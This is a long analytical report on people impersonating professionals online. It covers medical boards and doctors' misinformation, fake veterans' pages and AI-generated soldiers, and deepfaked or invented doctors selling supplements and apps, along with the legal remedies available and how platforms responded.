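Boards do not publish complaints that they dismiss, so they may have looked into many more cases than they punished. Saver's explanation is mostly that boards have little money and act mainly on complaints, which usually come from patients and their families. Someone who watches a video by a doctor they have never met is unlikely to complain, and may not realise that its claims are false. There was also political pressure in at least Tennessee, where lawmakers threatened to dissolve the medical board after it warned doctors about misinformation. Respectful Insolence's *physicians are their own worst enemies with respect to misinformation* (2024), a doctor's blog post about the Twitter study, argues more harshly that boards had failed to protect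 patients from quacks for decades and that the pandemic only made this obvious.

The law also limits medical boards. The First Amendment protects even false statements, and doctors keep that protection when they get a licence. Boards may regulate professional conduct in ways that incidentally restrict speech, but courts have not settled where conduct ends and speech begins. In 2022, California passed a law confirming that its boards could discipline doctors for COVID-19 misinformation. Federal judges disagreed about the law, one blocked it as too vague, and the legislature repealed it.

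In a law review article, Saver (2024) warned that such a loose term gives boards wide discretion, which they could use against unorthodox ideas that might turn out to be right, or to protect established doctors from competitors. Some posts that Sule and colleagues classed as misinformation are hard to judge as simply true or false. One combined a factual claim with a political demand, calling for natural immunity to be recognised as at least as good as vaccination and for mandates to end.

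A case in Maine concerns whether a doctor's public statements are part of medical practice. In October 2021 someone who had never been a patient of Dr. Meryl Nass complained to the state medical board about a video and her website. Nass replied that the board had no authority over what she said in her private life. The board answered that she had spoken as a physician, and that patients and the public could be misled. It suspended her in January 2022, partly over her public statements.

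Both positions have some merit. People listen to a doctor on vaccines because of a title that the state helps to guarantee, so the state has an interest in how the doctor uses it. But if a board can punish any licensed doctor who disagrees with it, the public loses a way to learn when the board is wrong, and official advice did change during the pandemic.

Courts have recently been more receptive to the doctors. In August 2026 a federal judge allowed Nass's suit against board members to proceed, according to Reason's *Suit Alleging Medical Establishment's Desire to Compel Doctors "to Toe the Line"* (2026). The judge wrote that, on the facts she alleged, political influence "would appear to have been the point." The next month a federal appeals court revived a suit by Scott Jensen, a doctor and politician whom Minnesota's board had investigated several times after complaints about his statements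 on COVID-19. MPR News' *Court of Appeals says Scott Jensen’s free speech suit against medical board can continue* (2026) quotes the court's finding that the investigations had caused him "to speak less and spend more", which was enough for a court to hear the case. Neither ruling decides whether a board may discipline a doctor for such speech, but the Minnesota ruling means that a board can be sued for an investigation alone.

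## False veterans and a false nurse

Veterans' authority comes from their service, and no board licenses them. People were posing as American veterans on a large scale several years before AI could generate a convincing soldier.

### The foreign-run pages of 2015 to 2019

In August 2017 Kristofer Goldsmith, an Iraq veteran, was helping manage social media for Vietnam Veterans of America (VVA), a membership organisation of about 86,000 people with a charter from Congress. He found a Facebook page called "Vietnam Vets of America" with VVA's logo and a web address ending in ".eu". *Testimony Of Vietnam Veterans of America* (Goldsmith, 2019) records him telling a House committee that he first took it for the work of a European chapter. He thought the posts were so good that VVA might offer their makers a job.

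Goldsmith changed his mind over a story about a plan to cut some veterans' benefits. Whoever ran the page had copied a Stars and Stripes article about the president's May budget word for word and given it a September date. A post under VVA's name urged followers to express their outrage and share the story, and it reached thousands of veterans. Goldsmith recognised the article because he worked on veterans' policy. Few members would have, and a fact-checker would have found nothing wrong with the text except the date.

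The false page had 30,000 followers in November 2016 and 196,567 by October 2017, according to the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs report *Hijacking Our Heroes* (2020). VVA's real page had collected about 137,000 likes since 2010, so anyone who judged by size would have taken the false page for the real one.

VVA complained to Facebook about the logo, and the page's operators deleted the logo. Facebook then told VVA that the page's name broke no rules and that VVA should teach its own members which page was real. Facebook removed the page on copyright grounds in late October, two months after VVA's first complaint. Goldsmith adds that members of Congress had just questioned Facebook's representatives about the page.

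The same operator returned in early 2018 with new pages but forgot to hide who had registered the website. The registration led to Plovdiv in Bulgaria and to the name Nikola Mitov, which may be a pseudonym.

After a two-year investigation, Goldsmith (2019), in *VVA Investigative Report*, described pages aimed at American veterans with administrators in at least 30 countries, mostly in Eastern Europe and Vietnam. Air Force Times (2019) noted that some of the pages supported Donald Trump and some attacked him.

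| Facebook page | Where its administrators were | Followers | What it offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam Vets of America | Bulgaria | 196,567 | Real stories about benefit cuts, with new dates |
| Veterans of Vietnam | Russia, Ukraine and Italy | Nearly 160,000 | Links to websites about the war and veterans' benefits |
| Vets for Trump, while hijacked in 2019 | Mainly North Macedonia | About 131,000 | Attacks on Democratic candidates |
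| Vietnam Veterans Advocacy Group | Outside the US | More than 100,000 | Articles for Obama and against Trump |
| Vietnam Veterans | Outside the US | Tens of thousands | Merchandise supporting Trump's election |

Graphika, a firm that analyses social networks, told the House committee that 41 such pages had 18.3 million followers between them. Axios' *Fake Facebook pages for veterans raised cash, spread lies for years* gives VVA's wider count as more than 150 pages with a reach of over 32 million. Facebook took down about a third of the 150 after VVA reported them. These totals are hard to interpret because they count somebody who follows ten pages ten times.

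### Money or politics

Some of the activity was clearly political. The Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran online influence campaigns, placed at least 113 advertisements aimed at veterans or using them as props. At least two showed Goldsmith's friend Luis Carlos Montalván, an army captain known for his work on service dogs, who died in 2016.

Many other operators were selling things, such as counterfeit coins and flags with VVA's logo. Political posts are weak evidence of a page owner's motive, because anger easily attracts followers. The House Committee on Veterans' Affairs explained that operators could use divisive posts to build an audience and later sell it merchandise or target it with romance scams. A Bulgarian with no interest in American football could therefore profit from posting about players who knelt during the national anthem.

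The motive is hardest to judge in the case of "Vets for Trump." Its American owners hired a Macedonian firm to increase the page's advertising revenue, and the firm locked them out for several months in 2019. The new operators attacked four congresswomen of colour, posted false information about who could vote, and directed would-be donors to their own PayPal account. They told VVA and The Washington Post that it was "just business." Goldsmith doubted this because they sold no merchandise and linked to no ad-filled pages, and the occasional donation probably did not cover their costs. But they may have been building an audience to exploit or sell later, so losing money early on would not rule out a profit motive.

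Goldsmith also suspected an international conspiracy, partly because pages run from unrelated countries reposted the same Russian material. That inference seems weaker, because copying a viral post is easy and a Vietnamese merchandise seller could do it without any contact with Russians.

The committee's Republicans dissented from much of its report. They pointed out that veterans disagreed about kneeling, and that "Vets for Trump" posted similar material when Americans ran it. They were right that the opinions were legitimate. But the posters lied about who they were, and a platform that removes such posts for being divisive will also remove similar posts by real veterans.

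Other impostors used the identities of individual veterans. Goldsmith described criminals in Nigeria who took soldiers' photographs, joined online groups for bereaved military families and courted the widows and widowers, knowing that a death in service brings a large insurance payment. Some of the photographs showed soldiers who had been killed. Lee Zeldin, a congressman and veteran, found that impostors had used pictures of him and his children to portray a widower looking for love. To the victim, these false identities amount to clones, and the criminals made them by copying photographs.

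### Soldiers made with AI

A stolen photograph shows a real person, who may find out and complain. An AI-generated soldier removes that risk and can appear in as many scenes as the operator wants.

The most successful example so far is "Jessica Foster", a blonde American soldier who first appeared on Instagram at Thanksgiving 2025 and had more than a million followers four months later. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Thousands have swooned over this MAGA dream girl. She’s made with AI* (2026), a Washington Post story, describes pictures of her beside a fighter jet, with Trump and with Vladimir Putin. The Army found no record of her. Her insignia were a mix of a staff sergeant's and a one-star general's, and one uniform had her first name where the surname belongs.

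The pro-Trump account did not disclose that she was AI-generated, and thousands of commenters responded as if she were real. It directed them to her sexual content on OnlyFans, a subscription site with a lot of pornography. OnlyFans removed her because its rules require every creator to be a verified human adult. She then appeared on Fanvue, which allows AI-generated models and labels them.

Most of the other accounts follow a simpler formula. In the PolitiFact article *Social media clips of crying U.S. soldiers may be AI-generated*, Tuquero (2026) found 11 accounts on TikTok, Facebook and YouTube that mainly posted AI-made clips of American service members during the war with Iran. Together, the accounts had more than 174,000 followers and 29.6 million views. In a typical clip, a soldier stands freezing in the snow, tells her parents not to worry, and asks whether she has earned a follow.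 One video of a man weeping near a flag-draped coffin, on the TikTok account "Usa Soldier Life", had more than 764,000 views.

How these accounts might make money is less clear than in Foster's case. Many of the 11 accounts did not appear to be selling anything, and Facebook said that the pages it removed earned nothing from its payment programmes. "Brave Marine", a Facebook page with 31,000 followers, linked to a site of job listings for a maritime company. The telephone number in that site's registration had previously been connected to fraud campaigns. Daniel Schiff, a technology policy researcher at Purdue University, told Tuquero that operators may first build a following with sympathetic posts and add links later. The House committee described the older pages as working the same way.

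Veterans appear in a separate genre, in which somebody in authority humiliates an old man and then learns who he is. *Prebunk* (Payne, 2026), an article for the fact-checking site Lead Stories, describes a Navy officer turning an 89-year-old away from a ship until an admiral recognises his patch, and a bank full of people laughing at a veteran who wants to withdraw $2 million. The TikTok account @heart.touching.sto4 tagged one such video "#truestory", though at least one of the account's videos carried a label saying it was made by AI. The YouTube account @VeteransValor stated in a description that its stories were fiction.

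Tuquero found that people commenting on videos with these labels still did not seem to realise that the soldiers were fake. Sceptics who argue with them may help the videos spread, because platforms treat a comment as a sign of interest and show the post to more people. Daniel Trielli, who teaches media at the University of Maryland, made that point to WMAR-2 News, a Baltimore television station.

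Platforms have mostly acted when a journalist asked. All the accounts that Tuquero reported were gone by 15 April 2026. TikTok cited its rule against misleading AI content on matters of public importance, and YouTube cited its spam policy. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, removed three veteran-themed pages after WMAR-2 News inquired, but did not confirm that AI had made everything on them. It told the station that it cannot label all AI content because many generators add no identifying signal and people remove the signals that exist. Instagram has since tried to stop AI personas from passing as human, according to TechSpot's *Instagram is making it harder for AI-generated personas to pass themselves off* (2026).

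New pages replace the old ones quickly. In *Facebook Is Letting Accounts Commit Stolen Valor Using AI Slop of Troops*, Wilkins (2026) describes "America's Honor", a Facebook page that began posting in July 2026 and had over 113,000 followers by October. One of its soldiers asks viewers to remember that he was "someone's son" and to follow the page if they still support veterans.

The 2017 pages misinformed veterans about their benefits, whereas most of these videos make almost no claims. Their clearest harm is to military families. Shannon Razsadin, who runs the Military Family Advisory Network, a charity, told Tuquero that the clips frighten relatives who are already anxious. The clips also appear on the same platforms that the armed forces use to send those relatives genuine news. Joan Donovan, who studies media manipulation at Boston University, warned in the Washington Post story that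 anonymous operators could use such accounts for wartime propaganda, but none of these reports documents a case.

### Whether a military source persuades

The House committee wrote that a false link to veterans makes a story more credible and more likely to spread, but it offered no experiment to support this. The false pages' follower counts aren't good evidence for it either, because their operators also posted often and chose emotional subjects, which may also have attracted followers.

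The closest experimental evidence concerns generals. Golby, Feaver and Dropp, in *Elite Military Cues and Public Opinion About the Use of Military Force* (2018), told some survey respondents that senior military leaders supported a proposed use of force, and others that they opposed it. Opposition lowered public support by about 7 percentage points, and approval raised it by about 3. The effects may differ because people already assume that generals favour military action, so they learn more from an objection.

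Those effects are modest, and they come from senior officers advising on their own subject. An anonymous account with "Army veteran" in its profile has much less authority. Nobody seems to have tested that case as Jalbert and colleagues tested medical credentials. Gallup found that Republicans rate veterans much higher than Democrats do, which suggests that the effect would vary with the audience. But the evidence is too limited to say how much a false veteran gains from the claim, or whether it helps on subjects other than those such as war and veterans' benefits.

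For the AI soldiers it may hardly matter. They ask for a follow, which costs the viewer nothing, so pity may be enough.

### Why lying about service is often lawful

In 2007 Xavier Alvarez, a newly elected member of a water board in California, introduced himself at a public meeting as a retired marine who had received the Medal of Honor, the highest American military decoration. He had never served in the military. Prosecutors charged him under the Stolen Valor Act of 2005, which made it a crime to falsely claim a military decoration, whatever the reason for the lie.

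The Supreme Court struck the law down six to three in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012). Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for four justices, held that a statement does not lose First Amendment protection merely because it is false. Governments may punish fraud, perjury and posing as a federal official, but those offences involve some harm beyond the lie itself. Kennedy saw no clear limit to the subjects on which the state could punish lies if it could punish a bare lie about medals. He thought exposing such lies was a sufficient remedy, and suggested that the government publish a database of medal winners.

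Justices Stephen Breyer and Elena Kagan agreed that the law went too far but thought a narrower one could survive. Justice Samuel Alito, in dissent, wrote that such lies have no value worth protecting and cheapen real medals. He also doubted the database, because the Defense Department had said it could cover only certain top honours awarded since 2001, so nobody could have used it to check a man's claim to a Silver Star from Vietnam.

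Congress passed the narrower law, the Stolen Valor Act of 2013, the next year. It makes it a crime to fraudulently claim one of a list of honours, including the Medal of Honor, the Silver Star and the Purple Heart, to obtain "money, property, or other tangible benefit". The maximum sentence is a year in prison.

Many lies about military service therefore remain legal. A man who invents a Purple Heart to win an argument online does not break the Act, because he seeks no tangible benefit. If he falsely says only that he fought in Iraq, he has claimed nothing on the Act's list, so prosecutors would need an ordinary fraud law even if he used the story to sell T-shirts. Jessica Foster's insignia suggested a rank and a Ranger school qualification, and the Act covers neither. It is doubtful whether followers count as a tangible benefit.

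The law is stricter with false doctors than with false veterans, because the state licenses medicine and forbids unlicensed people to claim to be physicians. Veterans need no licence, and there is no equivalent offence for falsely claiming to be one. Copying a veterans' organisation may not be illegal either. The House committee could not tell whether online impersonation is illegal when it does not lead to commercial or financial fraud, though the platforms' rules forbid it. Even when an offence is clear, it is hard to prosecute an operator in Plovdiv or Lagos.

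### The nurse at al-Shifa

In November 2023 a video spread in which a frightened woman said she was a nurse at al-Shifa, the largest hospital in Gaza. Speaking English and Arabic, she said Hamas had taken over the hospital and was stealing its fuel and medicine, and she urged civilians to leave. Israeli forces were closing in on al-Shifa, which Israel said Hamas was using as a command centre, and they entered it a few days later. The Israeli journalist Edy Cohen posted the video on X on 12 November, and his post had almost 17 million views, according to SBS News' *From Pallywood to US troops*, a collaboration with fact-checkers at RMIT University in Melbourne.

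That is more than half the combined views of Tuquero's 11 AI accounts, from one post of a clip. But X counts a view each time a post appears on a screen, and some viewers had come to mock the clip.

Her message depended on her being inside the hospital. A nursing register could not have checked that, since a real nurse could have recorded the same speech in another city, but the people who worked there could help. Misbar's fact-check *Israel’s Fabrication Unveiled* (2023) reported on 13 November that doctors at al-Shifa did not know her. Misbar also noticed that the sound of the explosions repeated, which suggests that somebody had added it. France 24's *Video of ‘nurse’ denouncing Hamas occupation of Al-Shifa hospital in Gaza* (2023) concluded that the clip was "most likely staged".

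Misbar's headline attributes the fabrication to Israel, but the evidence does not show who made the video. Israel's foreign ministry posted it and deleted it after a day of ridicule, according to an opinion piece on a site hosted by APC, a network of civil society groups. If so, the ministry was careless at best, but it could have found the clip online. Exposing the video discredited one supposed witness but did not settle what Hamas was doing at the hospital. The opinion piece argued that it also gave people a reason to doubt later evidence from the same side.

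The video of an alleged nurse in al-Shifa Hospital was made without AI, using a performer, a few props and some sound effects, and it spread further than most of the AI-generated soldiers have. People online claimed the performer was Hannah Abutbul, an Israeli influencer. She denied it, and when Haag (2023) checked the claim for the fact-checking organisation Logically Facts, in *No, this video of an alleged nurse in al-Shifa Hospital*, nobody had confirmed who the woman was.

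## Deepfakes of real doctors: the Taylor-Robinson videos

When a video clones a real professional, viewers can ask that person whether they really said those things, which nobody could do with the supposed nurse at al-Shifa. The real person still has a job, an email address and colleagues. David Taylor-Robinson, a professor of children's public health at the University of Liverpool, had no TikTok account when a colleague emailed him on 11 August 2025 to ask, "Are you aware you are on TikTok?"

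*Revealed* (2025), an investigation by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, describes how somebody altered footage of Taylor-Robinson's talk at a conference of Public Health England, then the government's public health agency, so that he seemed to be discussing the menopause. He is not an expert on the subject. In the most popular video, the fake Taylor-Robinson described "thermometer leg", supposedly a symptom in which women who get too hot at night stick one leg out from under the blanket. He then recommended a probiotic from a company called Wellness Nest, pointed viewers to a link in his profile and asked husbands to pass the video on.

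The account, @better_healthy_life, posted several videos of him and eight of Duncan Selbie, the agency's former chief executive, who had spoken at the same conference. It also posted one of Natalia Zubarevich, a Russian economist, in which she appeared to talk about the menopause in both American and British accents. *Deepfake 'doctors'* (2026), a briefing by the law firm CMS, puts the number of videos Full Fact found in the hundreds, but Full Fact published no total.

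By the time TikTok banned the account, the thermometer leg video had more than 365,000 views, 7,691 likes, 459 comments and 2,878 bookmarks. The view count doesn't measure how many people believed the video, but some comments suggest that viewers did. One woman wrote "OMG that's so me", and another commenter thought the products sounded good but expensive. The wife of one of Taylor-Robinson's friends was almost fooled until their daughter told her it was fake.

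Many people sleep with a leg out of bed, so viewers could confirm the "symptom" from their own experience. This fits the finding by Kuutila and colleagues that people judge health posts largely by whether the claim matches what they already believe. The makers seem to have cared little about the speaker's field, since Selbie was an administrator and Zubarevich studies economics, as long as the speaker looked and sounded like an expert in front of an audience.

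### How such a clip is made

The maker starts with a clear recording of the person's face and voice, such as a conference talk or podcast. EBU Spotlight's *'Deepfake epidemic'* traced a TikTok advertisement featuring the surgeon Karan Rajan to a real podcast interview. The advertisement was for a product that supposedly treated high cortisol. Some of the Taylor-Robinson videos used footage of his appearance before a parliamentary committee in May 2025.

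Voice-cloning software then learns the pitch, accent and rhythm of the person's speech from the recording, and can read out any script in that voice. A second program redraws the lips and jaw in each frame to fit the new sound. The rest of the footage, including the room, the lectern and the speaker's gestures, can stay as recorded. The result therefore has far fewer of the odd shadows and stiff movements that gave away the Kenyan video.

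The last step is the sales link, usually in the account's profile. Some of the web addresses that Full Fact found ended in "?ref=" and a code. Sellers commonly use such codes to record which promoter sent a customer, so they can pay that promoter a commission. Wellness Nest pays people for sales made through their links, a practice called affiliate marketing.

Full Fact also found a blog explaining how to earn money from Wellness Nest by making deepfakes. It linked to guides on whom to impersonate, how to write scripts in several languages and how to avoid the platforms' detection systems. Someone following the guides would need no product, medical knowledge or acting ability.

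### The company's reply

Wellness Nest told Full Fact that "these affiliate accounts are 100% unaffiliated with Wellness Nest." It also sent a statement it had published in July 2025, after the French newspaper *20 Minutes* reported on similar videos of prominent French people. In the statement, the company denied ever using AI-generated content or paying celebrities. It said it barred affiliates from exaggerating and asked them to take down posts that broke its rules, but that a small team could not monitor promoters around the world.

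Full Fact asked whether any of the links belonged to the affiliate programme, whether they had produced sales, and whether the company had ever dropped an affiliate over a deepfake, but got no answer. Full Fact found that the website behind the links sold products like those in the videos, but Boucher (2025), in *Investigation reveals AI deepfake doctors spreading misinformation and endorsing supplements*, reported that the company's website did not list them.

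The evidence is equally consistent with promoters cheating without Wellness Nest's knowledge and with the company preferring not to find out. Wellness Nest could help settle the matter by disclosing whether it paid commission on the codes in those links.

### The complaints to TikTok

The university's communications team reported the videos first, and TikTok replied that it had found no violation. Taylor-Robinson and his children then reported them too. A couple of days later TikTok told him that the videos did break its guidelines. It restricted their visibility and stopped recommending them, but left them up.

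The Health Foundation, a charity that funds Full Fact's health work, heard about the case and contacted Full Fact. Full Fact emailed TikTok on 24 September, more than six weeks after Taylor-Robinson learned of the videos. TikTok then banned the account permanently. It admitted that it should have deleted the posts sooner, blamed a moderation error, and cited its rules on impersonation and misinformation.

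One moderating error could explain TikTok's first reply, but the second is harder to excuse, because TikTok had by then accepted that the videos broke its rules and still did not remove them. Better detection software would not have helped, because the professor and his employer had already told TikTok that the videos were fake.

YouTube kept the videos that Full Fact reported and labelled them "altered or synthetic content". Meta said that it removes harmful misinformation, but Full Fact could see no action against the accounts it had flagged. X had not replied when Full Fact published.

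Removing a video does little to prevent new ones. TikTok told Full Fact that when it learns of a synthetic clip that breaks its rules, it writes detection rules to catch similar versions (*New wave of fake stories about curbs on personal freedoms*). Those rules should stop copies of the thermometer leg video, but a deepfake of a different professor reading a new script may get past them. In 2024, Meta removed fake endorsements by the Australian science broadcaster Karl Kruszelnicki only after journalists asked about them, and new versions appeared within days, according to ABC's *Scammers are using a fake, AI-generated Dr Karl to sell health pills*.

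### Taiwan: the sellers behind the clones

In Taiwan, scammers have impersonated the glaucoma specialist Da-Wen Lu since at least 2022, when they used his identity to sell eye drops that supposedly cured almost every eye disease. *Doctors Impersonated, Patients Misled*, Chen's article for the Taiwan FactCheck Center, reports that they later used several AI versions of him to promote supplements for the heart and for dry eyes. Patients brought the products to his clinic to ask whether they should take them. Lu's hospital held press conferences and he went to the police, but patients kept buying them.

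Reporters looked up the registrations of three websites that sold the same products under Lu's name. Each site was registered for one year through a privacy service that hid the owner's identity. Two of the registrations listed locations in the Chinese provinces of Shanxi and Fujian, and the third listed Arizona. A registered location is weak evidence of where someone works, but many product labels also named factories in China.

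The surgeon Jin-Shing Chen estimates that more than a dozen campaigns have used his name. In one video, an AI version of him promotes lozenges that supposedly reverse pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs, and offers NT$100,000 of his own money to make them affordable. The news presenter who introduces him is also a deepfake. Chen has put up a notice outside his clinic saying that he does not sell medicine.

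Lu and Chen said that some of the eye drops may be little more than salt water, and that pills sold for lung disease are often mostly starch. Chen worries more about patients who put off proper treatment, including some with cancer.

### New Zealand: an advertisement with no address

People could at least report the Taylor-Robinson video, which had a public web page. In May 2026 a member of the public sent Divya Perumal, an Auckland eye surgeon specialising in glaucoma and cataracts, a link to a Facebook advertisement. In it, a deepfake of Perumal told a deepfake of the journalist Mike McRoberts that she had invented a treatment that restored sight and that a medical cartel was hiding it.

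The real McRoberts then interviewed the real Perumal and reported in *Deepfake eye scam a 'public safety risk'* that Perumal thought the footage came from her clinic's YouTube channel, which carries educational videos for other eye specialists. Perumal told the police, the online safety agency Netsafe, the company hosting the website and her professional college. But she could not report the advertisement to Meta as a scam, because the form required a Facebook address and the advertisement had none.

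Perumal believes that it was a "dark ad", which appears only to the users an advertiser selects and not on any public page, so a doctor may never see one that impersonates her. She suspects it targeted elderly New Zealanders with eye disease (Jones, 2026, *Auckland ophthalmologist victim of deepfake video*). She complained that Meta had built its automated reporting tools for copyright disputes, and she wants a separate route for medical professionals. She also made her case in *New Zealand Doctor* on 29 July, under the headline "Medical deepfakes target the vulnerable and degrade trust", according to the blog post *Your Doctor Is Being Cloned* (SmarterArticles, 2026).

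Perumal knew of nobody who had managed to buy the product. An elderly woman with end-stage glaucoma had tried, but her bank refused the payment. When payments failed, the sellers urged customers to send their card details before a deadline. The banks could block a suspicious payment without knowing whether the doctor in the video was real.

Other patients did act on what a clone told them. In a warning published by Health NZ, New Zealand's public health service, a Dr Murphy described people who had stopped taking their diabetes medication, which was dangerous, and sent money for other products because they thought she had recommended it. She did not give a number, and her account covers only the people who contacted her. Still, it is more direct evidence that people act on such advice than most of the experiments on titles provide.

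Knowing the doctor does not reliably protect a patient either. According to SmarterArticles, Beth Holland, an American with lipedema, a painful chronic condition, paid $300 for a useless cream after seeing a deepfake of her own doctor recommend it. Her card company refunded the money.

### What a cloned doctor can do in law

English law gives people no general right to control their own image, so a doctor whose likeness is cloned has to rely on laws made for other purposes. CMS lists privacy, defamation and passing off (which covers false endorsement), and says the videos also raise questions under consumer and advertising law.

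In a close precedent, the racing driver Eddie Irvine won a passing off case in 2002 against a radio station that had altered a photograph of him talking on the phone to show him holding a radio with the station's name on it. But a claimant has to show commercial goodwill and damage to it. That would be harder for a public health professor who endorses nothing than for Irvine, who earned money from endorsements.

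A defamation claimant has to show serious harm to their reputation. Doctors whose patients think they sell quack remedies may well be able to, but the claim gets weaker the more easily viewers recognise the fake. Defamation law also does not protect the dead, such as Michael Mosley, a British television doctor who died in 2024 and whom deepfake makers have repeatedly cloned.

Data protection law may be more useful, because a face and a voice are personal data and a person can demand their erasure without proving lost income or reputation. It is less clear how far a platform is responsible for data its users post. In December 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held in *Russmedia*, a case about a fake advertisement for sexual services, that the operator of an online marketplace shared responsibility for the personal data in such advertisements. That ruling does not bind British courts.

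British advertising rules treat supplements as food and ban health claims for food that refer to an individual doctor's recommendation. The probiotic advertisement would therefore have broken the rules even if Taylor-Robinson had recommended the product, so an enforcer would not have to prove that AI made the video.

Most recent laws on deepfakes do not fit these cases well:

| Law | What it does | Why it helps a cloned doctor little |
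|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act, United States, 2025 | Makes platforms remove reported material within 48 hours | Covers only intimate images |
| ELVIS Act, Tennessee, 2024 | Protects a person's voice as well as their name and likeness | Applies in one state, and the doctor still has to find the maker |
| AI Act, European Union | Makes people who use AI to create deepfakes disclose it, with a start date of August 2026 | Swindlers will not label their own fakes |
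| Online Safety Act, United Kingdom, 2023 | Makes platforms take down fraud posted by users once they know of it | The platform first has to accept that the post is fraud |

American platforms also have broad immunity for what their users post. Intellectual property claims are an exception, but federal appeals courts disagree on whether these include claims under state law over the use of a person's likeness. One court ruled in 2021 that they do, after the Philadelphia newsreader Karen Hepp sued Facebook over a dating advertisement that used her photograph. Axios reported in May 2026 that California was considering an explicit ban on deepfakes of doctors. Pelley (2026) reported in *Deepfake doctors peddling bogus cures are becoming more convincing* that Canada still had no clear way to get such videos taken down.

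The strongest remedy so far comes from India. SmarterArticles reports that in October 2026 the Delhi High Court permanently barred social media accounts from using the name, face or voice of the heart surgeon Devi Shetty in deepfakes promoting false cures. An earlier order had required Meta and Google to remove the videos and disclose details of the accounts. Disclosure matters most, because the other claims are of little use against an anonymous maker. But Shetty is famous and could afford to go to court, while most doctors would have to weigh the cost against the chance that the video reappears the next day.

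### What the medical associations propose

The American Medical Association would shift much of this work away from doctors. Its framework, published in April 2026, would require a doctor's consent to an AI likeness to be separate, specific and revocable. Advertisers and digital health companies would have to check that a doctor had agreed before using the doctor's identity to market anything related to health. Platforms would have to provide quick takedown procedures and keep records of how AI content was made and distributed. A federal agency could demand those records, seek penalties and publish a yearly report on how well takedowns worked.

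The association's proposed ban on misleading deepfakes should leave room for parody. The mandatory labels and watermarks in the same framework would do little against people who already lie about who is speaking. The duty on advertisers would have more effect if platforms enforced it, because an anonymous seller can ignore a law more easily than a platform's refusal to run the advertisement.

Danielle McMullen, president of the Australian Medical Association, asked the communications minister for clear and enforceable rules on online health advertising. The association has also pressed the government to give priority to a legal "digital duty of care" for platforms, according to The Medical Republic's *Deepfake doctors put GPs on the frontline*. That article quotes Norman Swan, a doctor and broadcaster whom scammers have cloned for almost two years. He had spoken to senior staff at Meta and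 said effectively nothing had changed.

Rules on advertising would protect patients from both cloned and invented doctors, because they do not depend on anyone's likeness. A real doctor who has been cloned can enforce a right to their identity, but when the doctor is invented, there is no real person to complain.

### Why a licence check does not help

A patient who looks up Perumal, Lu or Sanjay Gupta in a licence register finds a real doctor. Registers show whether a doctor may practise, but they don't record whether the doctor recommended a product, which is what the patient needs to know.

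Identity verification also fails in many of these cases. It can catch an impostor who opens an account in a doctor's name, but @better_healthy_life was never presented as Taylor-Robinson's account. Its owner could have shown TikTok a passport, received a badge and kept posting deepfakes of him.

Asking the real doctor works, but it is slow. Wei-Ming Chen, who runs Taipei Veterans General Hospital, told the Taiwan FactCheck Center that some patients spend a lot on these products and then go to considerable trouble to get an appointment to ask whether the advertisement was real. Staff on the hospital's main telephone line save time by telling callers that its doctors do not sell medicine online, so nobody has to investigate each video.

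Before running an advertisement that shows a doctor, a platform could ask the doctor whether the video is real, so that patients don't have to. Nobody reviews ordinary posts in advance, but the platform could at least act once the doctor says a video is fake. Taylor-Robinson had already told TikTok that the videos were fake when it decided to leave them up.

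## Invented doctors in advertising: the Kilo network

When an advertisement uses an invented doctor, there is no real doctor to report it, so someone else has to notice that the person does not exist. On 1 December 2026, seven newsrooms published a large investigation into such doctors. Silverman (2026), in *The doctors weren’t real. The €400 million business was*, describes more than 70 invented doctors and health experts who promoted diet apps, supplements and devices. The newsrooms traced them to Kilo grupė, a company in Vilnius, Lithuania.

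Silverman writes for Indicator, an investigative outlet whose partners on the project included Le Monde and the German broadcaster NDR. The journalists analysed more than 30,000 advertisements on Meta's platforms and hundreds of articles on websites linked to Kilo, obtained company records, and interviewed customers and former employees. They describe a network made up of Kilo, its subsidiaries, its partners and companies it has invested in. Some of these companies also used the names and likenesses of real doctors without permission.

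### From a pencil drawing to a diet app

One advertisement had the headline "Cardiologist Warns: Stop These 3 Habits" above a pencil drawing of a stomach. The text offered to "unlock powerful weight loss" and named Dr. Miranda Harris, supposedly a gynaecologist, as its authority. It appeared on screens in the European Union more than 76,000 times during 2025.

Anyone who clicked on it reached an article on Health Insider, one of the network's websites, about melting menopausal fat by flipping a "cortisol switch" (cortisol is a hormone the body releases under stress). The article quoted two invented doctors, Dr. Andrew Hart, an endocrinologist, and Dr. Julia Mitchell, a neurologist, and its byline named a third, Alexandra Pierce, MD. All three endorsed a real diet app called Beyond Body, which Hart called "a nutritionist in your pocket".

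After one click, the reader had seen four named doctors who agreed. A reader may wonder whether a single doctor recommending an app is mistaken or paid. Four are harder to suspect, although one copywriter could easily have invented them all. Researchers who studied antivaccine accounts on Twitter worried that users would misjudge how much doctors agreed, but most of those accounts presumably belonged to different people.

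The doctors' specialties suit the customer more than the product. None of the doctors was a dietitian, but a woman gaining weight during the menopause might well expect a gynaecologist or an endocrinologist to understand why. Güngör and colleagues found that a relevant degree also raises trust. An advertiser who invents a doctor can pick the degree to fit the audience, instead of having to find a real doctor with the right degree who likes the product.

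A sceptical reader would have had trouble checking any of this. Andrew Hart and Julia Mitchell are ordinary names, and a reader in Spain would first have had to work out which country had supposedly licensed them. Looking up the app might not have helped either, because the network also used scores of inauthentic customer reviews and Reddit posts.

Customers in North America and Europe complained about misleading subscription charges and products that did not work. A former Kilo marketing employee told the journalists that the diet products often came with unrealistic weight-loss promises meant to persuade people to pay for a subscription.

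Other products in the network came with medical claims. Kilo invested in Pulsetto, a device advertised as helping to treat symptoms of depression, and a sound therapy app called InnerFlo was promoted as helping to treat alcoholism. No medical evidence supports either claim. These claims seem more dangerous than the diet advertisements because people with depression or alcoholism who rely on these products may put off treatment that works.

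### Which of the doctors AI made

More than 3,000 of the analysed advertisements quoted "Dr. Elizabeth Hartman, MD, Endocrinologist", the case with the clearest evidence of AI. According to *Inside the Kiloverse*, Indicator's overview of the project, the advertisements used at least 40 different photos of her. Many were AI-generated, stock images or impossible to verify.

Even Hartman did not depend on AI, since picture libraries could supply some of her faces. The other doctors in the "Cardiologist Warns" sale needed only a name, a specialty and a sentence or two to quote, and the advertisement showed a drawing where it might have shown a face. AI did not necessarily make all of the more than 70 personas.

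The World Medical Association, which represents national doctors' associations, told the journalists that AI tools now make it possible to create fake medical experts "at unprecedented scale", and said the investigation had found another example of such abuses. That is fair for Hartman's generated portraits, but the invented names, the websites made to look like health news and the false reviews would have worked just as well ten years ago.

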